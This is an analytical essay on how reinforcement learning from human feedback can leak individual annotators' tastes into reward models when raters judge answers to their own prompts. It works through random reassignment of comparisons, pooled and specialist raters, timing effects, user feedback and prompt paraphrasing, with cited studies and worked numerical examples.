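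*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models strongly adapt their style to the text they are continuing. Later training seems to remove most of this adaptation. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in several other varieties, and followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. They measured how far the replies moved toward the user's variety, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the replies differ as much as the requests do). One model's score for informal English fell from 0.413 before assistant training to 0.009 after preference training. Its score for British spelling fell from 0.171 to 0.058.

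The preference training nevertheless treated varieties of English differently. Kou and colleagues compared a reply in the user's variety with the same reply in Standard English and measured how much the training step had favoured each. After adjusting for how likely each reply was beforehand, they found that the step favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. They added this test after registering their plans. The registered test found an effect in the same direction in nine families, but the effect was clearly above zero in only two. A policy can thus learn a preference tied to a style of writing without showing much of it in its replies, and an audit of the replies alone would miss that preference.

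They also tested how much data a policy needs to learn to respond to style. They added comparisons to a small model's preference data in which the winning reply used the user's dialect and the losing one was the same reply in Standard English. With 20,000 added comparisons, 14% of the total, replies were no closer to the user's dialect on features the added comparisons did not cover. With 60,000, or 33%, replies moved closer on those features by 0.043 on average. But replies to people writing Standard English also picked up some dialect features, so the policy had linked the dialect only loosely to the users who wrote in it.

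Fitting one person would probably be hard if it took a third of a company's data, since no single worker supplies that much. But a much smaller share might be enough to link answer length or praise to a style, because answers that differ in these ways are common from the start. Dialect is harder to teach this way because the starting model almost never wrote it, so the factor p(1 − p) was close to zero and the training signal was weak.

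Telling a model who is asking affects the content of its answers. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), a larger Llama model's accuracy changed when the same question came with a different description of the person asking. The researchers concluded that the model's knowledge stayed the same and that the description affected which answer it gave.

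### What each side can infer

Someone who expects assistants to fit their raters can fairly claim that a policy will use an irrelevant cue if it predicts the reward, that a small minority of users can be enough for this to happen, and that conversation alone can supply the cue. All these conditions can be present when people rate responses to their own prompts, and ordinary evaluations might not detect the result.

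A sceptic can answer that the policies that learned to target a minority of users did so because researchers had designed users with opposite reactions. Shared tastes explain the documented sycophancy of real assistants well enough. A regression that ignores differences between individuals predicts the preferences of Anthropic's workers about as well as a large reward model does.

No evidence shows that any released assistant has learned a particular annotator's tastes, but no one has published a test for this. Companies whose workers rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves could run one cheaply. They could pick a prolific worker whose comparisons show a clear preference for short answers, and have a model rewrite a few hundred ordinary questions in that worker's style and in a colleague's. If the company's assistant gives shorter answers to the questions in the first worker's style,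 and an assistant trained without that worker's data does not, the company's assistant has learned something about that worker.

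## What separating authors from raters and reassigning comparisons removes

A company could also keep its assistant from learning a worker's tastes by changing who labels the comparisons. Under random reassignment, the company assigns each finished comparison to a rater at random, regardless of its text.

### Why a lottery works

Let t stand for everything the reward model reads in a comparison: the conversation so far, including the latest prompt, and both responses. The best possible prediction of the label is still the average over raters, weighted by how likely each one is to have judged this text. With own-prompt rating and a recognizable author, nearly all the weight falls on the author. A lottery that ignores t gives each rater k a constant weight wₖ, the share of all comparisons that go to that rater. Then

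P(A preferred, given t) = Σₖ wₖ · zₖ(t),

where zₖ(t) is the chance that rater k prefers response A.

Each rater's weight is now the same for every text t, so nothing a model learns about t, including who wrote it, changes the weights. Even a classifier that identified every author without error would give no information about who judged the text. The best a reward model can do is predict the pool's average opinion of each pair of responses.

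Barreto and colleagues say that ordinary reward modelling assumes the model predicts this average. But in their account of data collection, each rater's prompts come from that rater's own distribution, as with own-prompt rating. An ordinary reward model trained on such data predicts a different average, which gives more weight to raters who tend to send prompts like the one being scored. Randomly reassigning comparisons to raters removes this weighting, so the assumption holds.

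The proof requires the lottery to ignore both the prompt and the responses. The text must also exist before the draw, so the author has to finish the conversation first. If the rater's choice decided how the conversation continued, later prompts would contain the rater's earlier picks. Every rater must judge whatever arrives, because if Dragan could skip questions about baking, the remaining labels on baking would lean towards Ines's taste. Raters don't have to be consistent or agree with each other.

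The proof is about probabilities, so a real random assignment will still pair some authors and raters more often than expected. If an author's 3,400 comparisons go to 20 equally busy raters, each rater should get 5% of them, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. For an author with 20 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 points, so one rater may well judge three or four of them. A reward model could memorize these chance pairings, but they wouldn't help it predict new comparisons.

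### Reassigning only some of the comparisons

If Dragan picks the longer response 90% of the time, Ines picks it 30% of the time, and both rate their own prompts, a model that always recognizes who wrote the prompt is right 80% of the time. If a coin flip instead decides which of them rates each finished comparison, the longer response wins 60% of the time on both authors' prompts. The model can then do no better than 60% accuracy, which it gets by always predicting the longer response.

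Rating everything a second time costs money, so a company might reassign only half of the comparisons. The author then rates the half that isn't reassigned, plus another quarter assigned by the coin flip. The longer response wins 75% of the time on Dragan's prompts and 45% on Ines's. A model that recognizes authors perfectly predicts the longer response on Dragan's prompts and the shorter one on Ines's, and is right 65% of the time.

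In general, if the lottery covers a share s of the comparisons, the chance that a response wins on author a's prompts is

(1 − s) · zₐ + s · z̄,

where zₐ is the author's own chance of picking it and z̄ is the pool's average. Each author's departure from the average shrinks in proportion to 1 − s, whatever the size of the pool.

| Share of comparisons reassigned | Best accuracy | Best average loss | Extra score for the longer response on Dragan's prompts, compared with Ines's |
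|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.468 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 72.5% | 0.563 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.625 | 1.3 |
| 67% | 60% | 0.652 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.673 | 0 |

When two-thirds of the comparisons are reassigned, accuracy has already reached its lowest level, but the reward model still treats the two authors differently. A company that checked only accuracy would conclude that it had reassigned enough.

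Reinforcement learning can enlarge the differences between raters that remain after partial reassignment. With half of the comparisons reassigned, the reward model scores the longer response 0.2 points below the shorter one on Ines's prompts and 1.1 points above it on Dragan's. If the starting policy gives long answers half the time and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the formula for a policy trained to completion gives Ines a long answer 12% of the time and Dragan practically always. After full reassignment, both get long answers 98% of the time, even though Ines usually prefers short ones.

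### "Never the author" is a different rule

Separated rating stops authors from rating their own prompts but doesn't determine who rates them instead. With only two workers, Dragan must rate all of Ines's prompts and she must rate all of his. A model that can identify the author can then identify the rater, and its accuracy returns to 80%. The policy would learn to give Ines the long answers Dragan likes and Dragan the short answers Ines likes.

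The leak shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose N people each write and rate the same amount, and the rater is equally likely to be any of the N − 1 people other than the author. Knowing the author then rules out one possible rater, which gives log₂(N / (N − 1)) bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For 20 people, the leak is about 0.07 bits. With own-prompt rating, knowing the author identifies the rater, which gives log₂ N bits, or about 4.3 bits for the same 20 people.

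| People in the pool | Bits the author's name gives about the rater, own-prompt rating | Same, "never the author" | Shift on an atypical author's prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the effect of removing an author's vote from the average on the author's own prompts, when that author picks the longer response 30 points less often than the pool as a whole. The longer response gains 30 / (N − 1) points on those prompts. The model therefore learns to give authors slightly less of what they like, which is the opposite of the error the removal was meant to fix.

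If raters are assigned by a lottery over the full pool, author included, the assignment leaks nothing about who wrote the prompt. In a pool of 20, Ines would draw her own prompt about one time in 20. Allowing this keeps the raters' weights the same on every prompt.

The argument for barring her anyway is that she may favour a response that confirms an opinion she has stated. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the workforce believes a myth, the confirming response wins 38% of the time with random raters. If that workforce has 20 people, barring a believer from rating their own prompt leaves three believers among 19 raters, and the figure falls to 36%. With 20 or more workers, the two rules differ so little that a company can use whichever is easier to run. The full lottery protects better against rater-fitting when there are only a handful of workers.

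A larger pool of raters doesn't help if the company uses fixed partners. If Ines and Dragan always rate each other's prompts, they follow the "never the author" rule, but a model that can identify which of them wrote a prompt can also infer who rated it.

### What reassignment leaves in place

Reassigning comparisons at random doesn't remove mistakes that all raters make. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people rate comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The screen blurred all text except where the mouse pointed, which recorded what each person read. People skipped more words towards the end of a response, and they skipped more in the response they rejected (22 words on average) than in the one they chose (16). Many seem to decide before they finish reading. A reward model trained on such choices will undervalue a good final paragraph,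 no matter who rated what. Random assignment also won't stop raters from rewarding a persuasive falsehood that none of them can spot.

Raters also read the prompt and may react to how it looks. If most of them think a hurried lower-case question calls for a brief reply, the reward model will score brief replies higher on lower-case prompts. That preference comes from the raters' shared view of people who write this way, which may be wrong about Ines, and not from her own choices.

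The average also reflects only the people hired. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two groups of annotators in MultiPref, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, with two people from each group rating every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where each pair agreed, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Those are probably the easier comparisons, since the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time across the whole dataset. Jha expects the difference between groups to carry over into reward models but did not train any.

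Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on different people's ratings of a common set of texts. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five texts each from a set of 1,761 prompts with responses, all related to gender. The prompts came from existing benchmarks, so no participant had written any of the texts. The team then fine-tuned seven language models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For comparison, training on everybody's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the same scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The choice of raters therefore changes a model even when the raters wrote none of the texts, though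 the effects here were small.

Unequal workloads skew the average further. If Dragan does 80% of the rating and a lottery with those odds assigns the comparisons, the longer response wins 78% of the time on everyone's prompts, so authors remain uninformative but the average mostly reflects Dragan's taste. If Anthropic had reassigned its comparisons and kept the same workloads, the 20 or so workers with 80% of the data would still have dominated the average. However many other people took part, it would have been no more stable than an average over 31 equally busy raters, since 1 / Σ wₖ² is at most 31. A company can correct this by capping each person's ratings or by giving the busiest people's ratings less weight in training. Both corrections cost money, because a cap leaves the most productive workers idle and reweighting discounts work the company has paid for.

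The author also still decides what the prompts are about. If Ines writes a twentieth of the prompts and mostly asks about baking, the reward model and the policy will both train on a lot of baking prompts. The earlier turns of her conversations will contain the answers she preferred. Those answers help a model recognize her but no longer help it predict the label.

### Several raters per comparison

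Collecting several ratings of each comparison and keeping the majority's choice also limits one person's influence. If all the raters are chosen at random, knowing the author tells you no more about the result than it would with one random rater. If the author is one of three raters, some of the author's influence remains.

Suppose the other two raters come from a large pool that picks the longer response 60% of the time. They split 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and then the author's vote decides. The longer response wins 79% of the time on Dragan's prompts and 50% on Ines's. That gap is 29 points, compared with 60 under own-prompt rating. Keeping the three choices as separate training examples would reduce it further, to 20 points, because the author's choice would then have a weight of exactly one-third.

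Majority voting also exaggerates the pool's preferences. When each rater has a 60% chance of picking the longer response, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that both averaging and majority voting suppress a 40% minority. That is true of the final assistant, which will mostly give the higher-scoring answer. But a reward model trained on individual choices still reflects how close the split was, while one trained on majority labels overstates the majority's lead.

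Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings on the same texts, with about three raters per text. Compared with no fine-tuning, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each text by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, using only the first rater's answer by 0.146, and using only texts on which all raters agreed by 0.039. The amount of data explains part of this ranking. Raters disagreed on 85% of the texts, so requiring full agreement left only about 260 of the 1,761. But averaging reduced toxicity much more than using the first rater's answer, even though both give one label per text, so the other raters' answers contained useful information.

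*Hidden Consensus* (2026) found a similar loss in a small Malaysian study, where three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. About 230 of the responses were acceptable to at least two of the judges. Keeping one winner per prompt discards more than half of those 230.

Hiring several raters also achieves little if nobody resolves their disagreements. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a multilingual benchmark in which two people labelled each prompt and a third pass settled only some disagreements. On 10.6% of prompts, the two disagreed and there was no third pass. The benchmark kept the first person's label in 98.7% of those cases. In a preference dataset built this way, with the author as first rater, much of the author's influence would remain even though the records listed two raters.

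A company that only wants to break the link between author and label needs just one rating per comparison, from a randomly chosen rater. Three ratings of one comparison cost as much as one rating each of three comparisons, and the reward model averages over raters either way.

### Rating the same comparisons twice

Nobody appears to have taken comparisons rated by the people who wrote the prompts, had others rate them again, and trained a model on each set of labels. Several studies have done part of this.

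De Langis and colleagues had three new people re-rate each of 1,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, and these raters chose the same response as the original worker 59% of the time. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two options chosen about equally often, this means that any two of them agreed on about 62% of comparisons. They therefore agreed with each other slightly more than with the worker who wrote the prompt, as we would expect if authors judge answers to their own prompts a little differently. But the gap is only three or four points, and it could also arise because the original workers belonged to a different workforce several years earlier. The team trained no reward model on the new labels. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that experts re-judged 160 comparisons from a site where visitors vote on answers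 to their own prompts, but apparently no reward model was trained on those labels either.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on existing comparisons that human annotators had relabeled. Its experiments examined label quality, such as whether annotators did better with search engines, and didn't compare authors' ratings with other people's.

The closest precedent is a study of sarcasm, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019). Oprea and Magdy took 701 tweets that outsiders had labelled as sarcastic or not, and relabelled them by whether the author had added a tag such as #sarcasm. They trained the same models on each set of labels, using only the author's earlier tweets and not the tweet in question. The F1 scores were 0.46 to 0.55 on the outsiders' labels and 0.77 to 0.83 on the authors' own. They conclude that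 a person's history predicts when that person intends sarcasm but not when others perceive it.

Most of this difference may come from how common each label is. Outsiders called 27% of the tweets sarcastic, while 58% carried an author's sarcasm tag. If the F1 scores are for the sarcastic class, a program that called every tweet sarcastic would score 0.43 on the outsiders' labels and 0.73 on the authors' tags. The models beat that program by similar margins on both, and each test used only about 60 tweets. An author's identity can also legitimately help predict the label, because people who are often sarcastic write tweets that strangers find sarcastic. The independence argument implies only that knowing the author adds nothing once the model can read the text.

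A direct test for chat data would need about 40 workers who write prompts and rate the responses, as Anthropic's workers did, for 1,000 comparisons each. Researchers would then randomly assign each of the 40,000 comparisons to one of the same 40 people, since a new group might have different average preferences. These raters wouldn't see the author's choice. One reward model would train on the authors' labels and another on the reassigned raters' labels for the same comparisons.

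Accuracy would be a poor way to compare the two models, because recognizing authors probably improves it only slightly. If the workers' rates of picking the longer response follow a bell curve around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that used only length and recognized every author would gain just 1.7 points of accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports differences of up to 0.6 points between reward models trained on three similar samples of data, so the researchers would have to repeat each training run several times.

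A more sensitive measure is whether each reward model favors longer responses more on prompts from workers who prefer them. The lottery ratings show how often each worker picks the longer response on a random sample of everyone's prompts, to within about 1.6 points. Both models may follow workers' preferences to some extent, because people who like long answers may also ask questions that deserve them. If the model trained on the authors' labels does so more strongly, it has learned to fit the raters.

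The same data would allow three more checks:

- The researchers could mix the two sets of labels in different proportions, at no extra cost in ratings. If the argument above is right, each author's departure from the average should shrink as the lottery's share grows.
- On prompts that state an opinion, they could count how often the agreeing response wins under each set of labels. This would test the author-coupling conjecture without training any model.
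- They could ask authors to rate some of their own comparisons again a few weeks later, to find out how much of the disagreement between authors and other raters is plain inconsistency.

Finally, the researchers would train a policy against each reward model and test both policies on questions rewritten in each worker's style. If only the policy trained on the authors' labels adjusted its answers to the apparent writer, the cause would be having workers rate answers to their own prompts.

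Public data can't replace the new collection because Anthropic's comparisons have no public worker identifiers and, as Jha points out, no two participants in PRISM rate the same item. But the second set of ratings would be cheap by AI companies' standards. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for ten comparisons and a short tutorial. At that rate, 40,000 ratings would cost $12,000, though specialists would charge more.

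## What can still point to the rater after reassignment

Random reassignment hides the rater from a reward model only if the draw ignores everything the model reads. In practice, a company rarely holds one draw over all its data. It sends Polish conversations to people who read Polish, and this week's comparisons to whoever is working this week. Each such group j has its own lottery with its own odds, and the best possible prediction becomes

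P(A preferred, given t) = Σⱼ P(group j, given t) · Σₖ wₖⱼ · zₖ(t),

where t is the text of the comparison, wₖⱼ is rater k's share of the ratings in group j, and zₖ(t) is the chance that rater k prefers response A. If the text reveals the group, it also narrows down the rater.

A company that keeps rater identifiers can test for such links. It trains a classifier to name the rater from the text of a comparison, then checks whether the classifier does better than always naming the rater with the most comparisons. If 20 raters each did the same number, that guess is right 5% of the time, and on 10,000 unseen comparisons luck would rarely move the result by more than half a percentage point. Accuracy above that range means the text still helps identify the rater. The harm depends on how much the raters' tastes differ.

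### Specialists

For Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Scale AI recruited the raters for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated recruited those for multilingual prompts, which make up 8,063 of the 40,476 comparisons. A reward model can distinguish Korean from English, so it can tell which vendor's raters judged a comparison.

Scale AI's raters mostly called one response "better" than the other, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which made the responses more alike. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT's older conversations. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT and still got firm judgements, which counts against the second explanation. But an earlier Nvidia dataset, also built on ShareGPT, shows the same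 lean toward "slightly better" as Translated's labels. The dataset's description mentions no comparisons rated by both vendors, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Firmness alone doesn't change which response wins, but different pools of raters do sometimes pick different winners. Jha looked at the MultiPref comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these and, counting ties, gave different labels on 23.6%. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark, its creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons and gave different labels on 30.5%.

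These figures are less alarming than they look, because inconsistent raters with identical tastes would produce something similar. Suppose everyone in both pools picks the better response 80% of the time. Two people agree on the better response with probability 0.64 and on the worse one with probability 0.04. Among comparisons where both pairs are unanimous, the pairs then pick opposite winners

2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11%

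of the time. A reward model can exploit only a lasting difference between pools. The closest measure of that in Jha's study is how much each of six chatbots gained or lost when crowdworkers replaced experts, which was between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points of its win rate. The ranking of the six stayed the same. Jha doesn't report whether one pool likes longer answers than the other, which would matter more here.

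The choice of annotators can strongly affect some judgements. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Some of those reversals may be close votes that could have changed with any smaller group, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction.

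The risk is greatest with small pools of specialist raters. Indonesian accounts for 2.1% of HelpSteer3-Preference's multilingual part, or about 170 comparisons, which three people could easily rate. If the rate at which people pick the longer response has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for a group of three has a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with about 2 for a group of twenty. If a vendor happened to hire three people who prefer short answers, a chatbot could learn that Indonesian speakers want short answers.

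A company can fix this by having both pools rate the same random sample of comparisons in a language both can read, such as English. With 1,000 shared comparisons, it can measure the difference between the pools' rates of picking the longer response to within about 2 percentage points. It can then add a term for each pool's taste when training the reward model and drop that term when training the policy. Without shared comparisons, the model can't separate what Translated's raters like from what Korean prompts call for. Large workforces don't produce this overlap by accident. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that its 1,000 or so annotators rarely rated the same samples.

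Overlap also requires records of who rated what. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting information about annotators so that developers can balance assignments or reweight the data. It adds that developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

### Time

The style of a response can reveal when a company collected a comparison. Towards the end of its 2022 project, Anthropic retrained its assistants about once a week. Bai and colleagues caution that they did not hold the workforce fixed and that its quality probably improved. A comparison between two clumsy answers therefore probably dates from early in the project, when a somewhat different set of people was rating. Reassigning each week's comparisons among that week's workers would have hidden who made each one, but the style of the answers could still have pointed to the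 group rating at the time.

Suppose Ines rates responses in March, when the assistant fills them with emojis, and Dragan rates them in April, after the developers have stopped that. Ines picks the longer response 30% of the time and Dragan 90%. A reward model trained on both months will score longer responses 0.85 points lower than shorter ones when they contain emojis, and 2.2 points higher when they don't, even though neither rater considers emojis a reason to prefer shorter responses. By the end of training, the policy writes like the April assistant, so its responses will mostly follow Dragan's preference for length.

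Something like this happened at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team responded by changing its annotation guidelines and its mix of data, so the style of the responses and the instructions to raters changed at about the same time.

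The team also used comparisons from four batches to test reward models trained up to different dates. The table gives their accuracy when annotators rated the last response in an existing conversation.

| Reward model's newest training data | Sept 2024 batch | Oct batch | Nov batch | Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
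| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A model is right 72% to 75% of the time on batches it has trained on and 56% to 62% on later ones. The later batches had new prompts, newly trained assistants and perhaps new raters, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from the raters. Meta could find out by having December's raters judge a random sample of September's comparisons. If the September model predicted their choices about as well as it predicts those of September's raters, the raters hadn't changed in a way that affects the model's accuracy.

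The same raters may also judge differently from one month to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions or distressing material could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, for instance towards responses that comfort the user. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. In one of their illustrations, strain affects a fifth of the ratings and raises a comforting response's win rate in those by 15 percentage points. Its overall win rate then rises by 3 points and its reward by 0.12. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, a policy trained to completion would give the comforting response 77% of the time, up from 50%.

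Adding raters would not cancel a shift that they all share. Correlated raters also provide less information than their number suggests. For teams of n people whose judgements correlate by ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A thousand raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

A company can break the link with time by holding back finished comparisons and putting several months of them in each rater's queue in random order. Dragan then rates March's answers along with April's, and a rater's bad week no longer coincides with one version of the assistant. If some early raters have left, the current pool can rate a random sample from the whole project. Random order doesn't remove a shift that lasts throughout the project. To find one, the company needs the date and time of each rating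 so it can look for sudden changes in what raters prefer.

### The earlier turns of a conversation

Having one person write and another rate does not fully hide the rater if the rater steers the conversation. Suppose Ines types the messages while Dragan watches and picks the response she replies to. By the fourth exchange, the prompt contains three of his choices. In the earlier example of two raters with mild tastes, a model could use three choices to predict the next one correctly 53% of the time. Nine choices would raise that to 55%.

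The simplest remedy is to let Ines choose the responses while she chats, discard her choices as labels, and have other people rate the finished transcript. Her choices stay in the conversation and may still identify her, but they contain no information about the new rater. Every turn needs a new label. If the company re-rated only the last of four turns and kept her choices for the others, three-quarters of its labels would still come from her.

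The company can assign one new rater to the whole transcript or draw a rater separately for each turn. Either way, the text stays independent of the rater, because the new rater's choices don't affect the conversation. Using one rater takes less reading, since that person reads four exchanges once, while four separate raters read one, two, three and four exchanges, or ten in total. But it also makes chance imbalances in the pairing of authors and raters larger. If a prolific author's 860 conversations are randomly assigned to 20 people, each person's share varies around 5% with a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 points if the company draws a rater for each comparison. With that much data, either is tolerable.

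However the company divides the work, the rater must not see what comes after the two responses. If Dragan can read Ines's next message, he can tell which response she chose and may agree with her. Her preference would then return to the data under his name. Meta's raters avoided this because they read each conversation only up to the response they were judging, which Nie and colleagues call static annotation.

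Meta also collected interactive ratings, in which annotators chatted with a character and judged its responses as they went, so they were rating responses to their own prompts. Meta's reward models predicted these ratings less well than the static ones. The December model correctly predicted 66.9% of the December interactive comparisons, compared with 74.2% of the static ones. If recognizing the rater had helped a lot, we would expect the interactive choices to be easier to predict. The conversations also differed between the two sets, though, so this is only weak evidence that recognizing the rater didn't help much.

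Another remedy applies during the conversation. When Meta compared a new model with the previous one, it chose at random which of the two responses would continue the conversation, so the responses in the history don't reflect the annotator's preferences. The history still contains the annotator's own messages, so this removes only one of the two links in own-prompt rating.

### Text that raters write

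The independence argument covers the prompt and the two responses. It fails if a company adds something the rater wrote, such as an explanation of the choice. Classifiers can recognize people from their explanations, so a reward model that is given the explanation along with the responses can often identify the rater, no matter how the company assigned the work.

Companies also train models to imitate such writing. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback on chatbot responses, each piece 50 to 250 words long, and had other annotators edit the responses. They trained one model to imitate the feedback and another to imitate the edits. A model trained this way can pick up the writers' habits without any reward model.

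Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while later edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the editors' own opinions and to deleting being easier than writing.

Having different people write the feedback and make the edits had not prevented this, so the team had the faulty edits redone to follow the feedback. Editors also had to summarize their changes, and a language model checked which pieces of feedback each summary addressed. The team then used pairs of bad and good edits to train a model to tell them apart. The good edits were about 155 characters longer on average, which may have created a new, shared artifact, but lengths varied so much that length would be only a weak clue.

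In preference data, a company can treat an edited response as one more candidate and have a randomly chosen rater compare it with the original without knowing which is which. If the edited response automatically counts as the winner, the reward model learns to favour the editor's style whether or not anyone else likes it. The editor should also be someone who didn't write the prompt, or the model may learn to answer people in their own style.

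### Feedback from users

When a company learns from the users of its product, the author is necessarily also the rater. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing a comment. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Only continuing and thumbs-up were reliable enough to use, and only for choosing training examples. The main reward came from paid annotators' choices.

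A thumbs-up also lacks a protection that comparisons have. In a comparison, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the rater's generosity doesn't matter. A thumbs-up rates a single response, so nothing cancels. If Dragan gives one to nearly everything and Ines almost never does, a model can predict thumbs-ups partly from whether a prompt resembles Dragan's or Ines's. That is harmless when the company ranks several responses to the same prompt. But if it keeps only responses that score above a fixed threshold, as Meta did with its reward model's scores, prompts like Dragan's would be overrepresented in the training set.

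*Users as Annotators* proposes that a company show users responses from two models, one of which it knows to be better, and give more weight to users who usually pick the better model's response. This should reduce the influence of careless clicking, but the weighted choices still come from the people who wrote the prompts. Someone who likes short answers could also look careless if the better model writes at length.

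User feedback contains information about answer quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in real conversations followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on the feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

The most complete fix is to train on users' conversations but not their ratings. Meta did this with part of its traffic, removing identifying details from conversations and having paid annotators judge the responses. A company could assign those judgements to annotators at random. Where privacy or volume rules this out, it can limit how many ratings it takes from any one user and test its reward model on users whose ratings were not in the training data.

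### Disguising the prompt

Rewriting every prompt in a neutral style would be cheaper than hiring new raters, but it could replace reassignment only if it made authors unrecognizable. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, having a model paraphrase each prompt cut the share of correctly identified authors from 64.2% to 42.9%. Replacing a fifth of the letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets cut it only to 58.8%.

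Suppose raters judge answers to their own prompts, and a reward model's wrong predictions of the author are spread evenly over the other authors. The gap the model learns between one author's prompts and the average is then roughly proportional to how often it predicts the author correctly. Paraphrasing would therefore shrink the gap by a third, about as much as reassigning a third of the comparisons would.

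Paraphrasing probably hides authorship even less well than this result suggests. Patel and colleagues trained their classifier on the original prompts and paraphrased only the test prompts. A reward model would train on the paraphrases and could learn whatever traces of the author survive in them. However, the study used an older paraphrasing program, and a current language model might remove more of these traces.

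Pham and colleagues tried three defences against a system that links conversations by their embeddings. One rewrote every message in a formal style and the active voice. Another replaced names with placeholders and removed emojis, unusual capitals and catchphrases. The third added a passage meant to make the embedding model treat the conversation as being about something else. None of them greatly reduced the number of users the system identified. The added passage did the most to stop the system from grouping conversations by author, but a company is unlikely to want such text in its training data.

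This result makes the defences look weaker than they would be for training data, because Pham and colleagues count a user as identified if even one of their conversations gives them away. A defence that hid nine conversations out of ten could still fail by that measure, though it would remove most of what a reward model could use. Their groupings are the better guide because they take every conversation into account, but the two rewriting methods did little there too. Embeddings respond strongly to subject, and rewriting a question about sourdough in a formal style doesn't change its subject.

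Rewriting may still be worth doing for user feedback, where reassignment is hardest, as long as it preserves what the user asked for. But it doesn't remove the user's opinions. If a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and then rewards the response that agrees, a faithful paraphrase keeps the mistake, and the model is still rewarded for agreeing with it.

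## What is lost when someone other than the author rates

Reassignment removes some useful information. Suppose Ines types "how do i stop my dough sticking". One response tells her to wet her hands while kneading, and the other tells her to dust rice flour on the basket where the dough rises. Ines tore a loaf this morning getting it out of the basket, so she picks the second. Dragan, who bakes twice a year, remembers dough sticking to his fingers and picks the first. A rater who has never baked picks whichever is better written.

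All three judge conscientiously, but only Ines knows what she meant. She also knows that she has baked for years and doesn't need gluten explained. She will find out whether the advice worked when she bakes her next loaf, but an author who rates during the conversation has to choose before then.

The assistant sees only what Ines typed, so one label from her teaches it little. Authors' labels become valuable when many people type similar things. If seven in ten of them mean the basket, the basket answer will win about seven comparisons in ten, and the reward model learns what people usually mean. Outsiders' labels teach it what outsiders assume those people mean. If nearly every outsider thinks of sticky hands, hiring more of them won't help. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from web search. Some people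 type a query only to reach a particular website, and labellers who don't realize this give that site no credit.

### When authors and outsiders judge the same thing

The study most similar to chat comparisons comes from Google. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had typed for their own purposes. They then showed assessors two lists of ten results side by side and asked which they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query". Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors from the same pool, and nothing on the screen showed whose query it was.

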